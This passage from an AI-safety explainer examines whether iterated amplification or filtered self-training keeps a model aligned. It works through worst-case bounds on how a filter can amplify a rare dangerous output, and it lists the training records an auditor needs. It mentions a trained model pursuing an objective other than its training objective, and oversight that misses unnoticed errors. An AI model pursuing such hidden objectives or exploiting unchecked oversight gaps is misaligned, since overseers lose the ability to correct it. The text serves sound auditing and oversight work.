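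*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes another reason for optimism from Christiano. An agent that passes on its own preferences will also pass on any distortion in them. A corrigible agent, which helps people stay in control and correct it, would want its successor to share the overseer's preferences, even if its own copy of them is imperfect. Errors could then shrink from round to round. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares this idea to ordinary engineering, in which people build something bad, watch it break and improve it, but rejects it as a description of how corrigibility works. Engineers can only fix faults they notice, so this idea also depends on errors being noticed.

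Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* lists possible obstacles, including errors that amplification makes worse and that are hard to control. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, assesses iterated amplification partly on outer alignment (whether the training objective is a good one) and inner alignment (whether the trained model pursues it). Even an excellent overseer settles only the question of outer alignment, so the trained model could still pursue a different objective.

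Most training loops in use have no overseer that examines the model itself. A verifier for mathematics problems, for example, checks only the model's answers. The argument that each round preserves alignment therefore does not apply to these loops.

### A worked assessment

Suppose a developer has run eight rounds, keeping one of every four outputs for each problem, and human demonstrations made up 20% of the training data in each round. An assessor wants to know how common a dangerous kind of output could have become if the base model produced it once in a million attempts.

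Selection can at most quadruple an output's frequency in one round. By the same reasoning as the earlier mixing bound, the largest possible density ratio *R* after the next round is

*R*<sub>next</sub> = *h* + (1 − *h*) × 4 × *R*

where *h* is the human share and *R* starts at 1. This assumes exact training and demonstrations that contain the dangerous output as often as the base model's outputs do. With *h* = 0.2, the ratio can reach 3.4 after one round, 11 after two and about 12,000 after eight. The dangerous output could then make up 1.2% of what the model produces. With no human data at all, the figure would be 6.6%, so a share of 20% offers little protection.

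With 80% human data, the limit is 1.6 after one round and 3.5 after eight, and it never exceeds 4, no matter how many rounds follow. The probability of the dangerous output stays below four in a million, though the model also improves much less.

These limits describe the worst case, in which the filter picks the dangerous output whenever it appears. The next table adds two milder cases.

| Human share of each round's data | Filter indifferent to the output | Filter doubles its frequency | Filter quadruples its frequency |
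|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 20% | 1 | 57 | 12,000 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 384 |
| 80% | 1 | 1.3 | 3.5 |

*Density ratio after eight rounds*

If people never produce the dangerous output and the base model does so only out of uncertainty, including human demonstrations in the training data helps suppress it. With 80% human data, its frequency falls by at least a fifth each round, to at most about a sixth of the original after eight rounds. With 20%, it can still become 11,000 times as common over the same period. Imperfect training could reintroduce some of the uncertainty, but if this added one in a million to the output's frequency each round, the frequency would still stay below five in a million with 80% human data.

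The first developer therefore cannot claim that the model is bounded by human behaviour just because every round included human data. It would need evidence that the filter does not favour dangerous outputs. The second developer has a real limit if the records support the figures.

### What the assessor must ask for

1. The share of human data in every round, for each kind of problem, and who or what wrote it.
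2. Acceptance rates for individual problems. A pass-or-fail filter that accepts a quarter of outputs overall may accept only 1% on a hard problem. One round with 80% human data then allows a ratio of 0.8 + 0.2 × 100, or 20.8, on that problem.
3. The filter's errors, measured on the newest outputs and sorted by type. The assessor needs to know whether dangerous outputs pass more often than others, and whether the filter changed between rounds.
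4. The reference model behind every reported KL divergence and the number of times the developer reset it, with totals for whole outputs in both directions.
5. Scores for traits the filter does not check, from held-out questions like those described earlier.
6. The base model itself, so that the assessor can give it and the final model the same prompts, including unfamiliar ones. Comparing the final model with the previous round's is no substitute. In the 20% loop, the last round accounts for a factor of only 3.2 out of 12,000.

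The assessor also has to check how the developer arrived at the figure of one in a million. If *n* samples contain no example of a behaviour, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of one in a million by sampling therefore takes about three million outputs from the base model. If the developer drew only 3,000, the rate could be as high as one in 1,000. The limit on the behaviour's rate would then be 0.4% for the 80% loop, and there would be no limit for the 20% loop.

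The same arithmetic applies to tests of the final model. If the dangerous output has reached a rate of 1.2%, 250 samples have a 95% chance of including it. To confirm that the rate is below four in a million, the assessor would need about 750,000 samples without a single example, on prompts that represent the model's real use. A few hundred samples can therefore expose the first loop's worst case, but for the second loop the assessor has to rely mainly on the training records.
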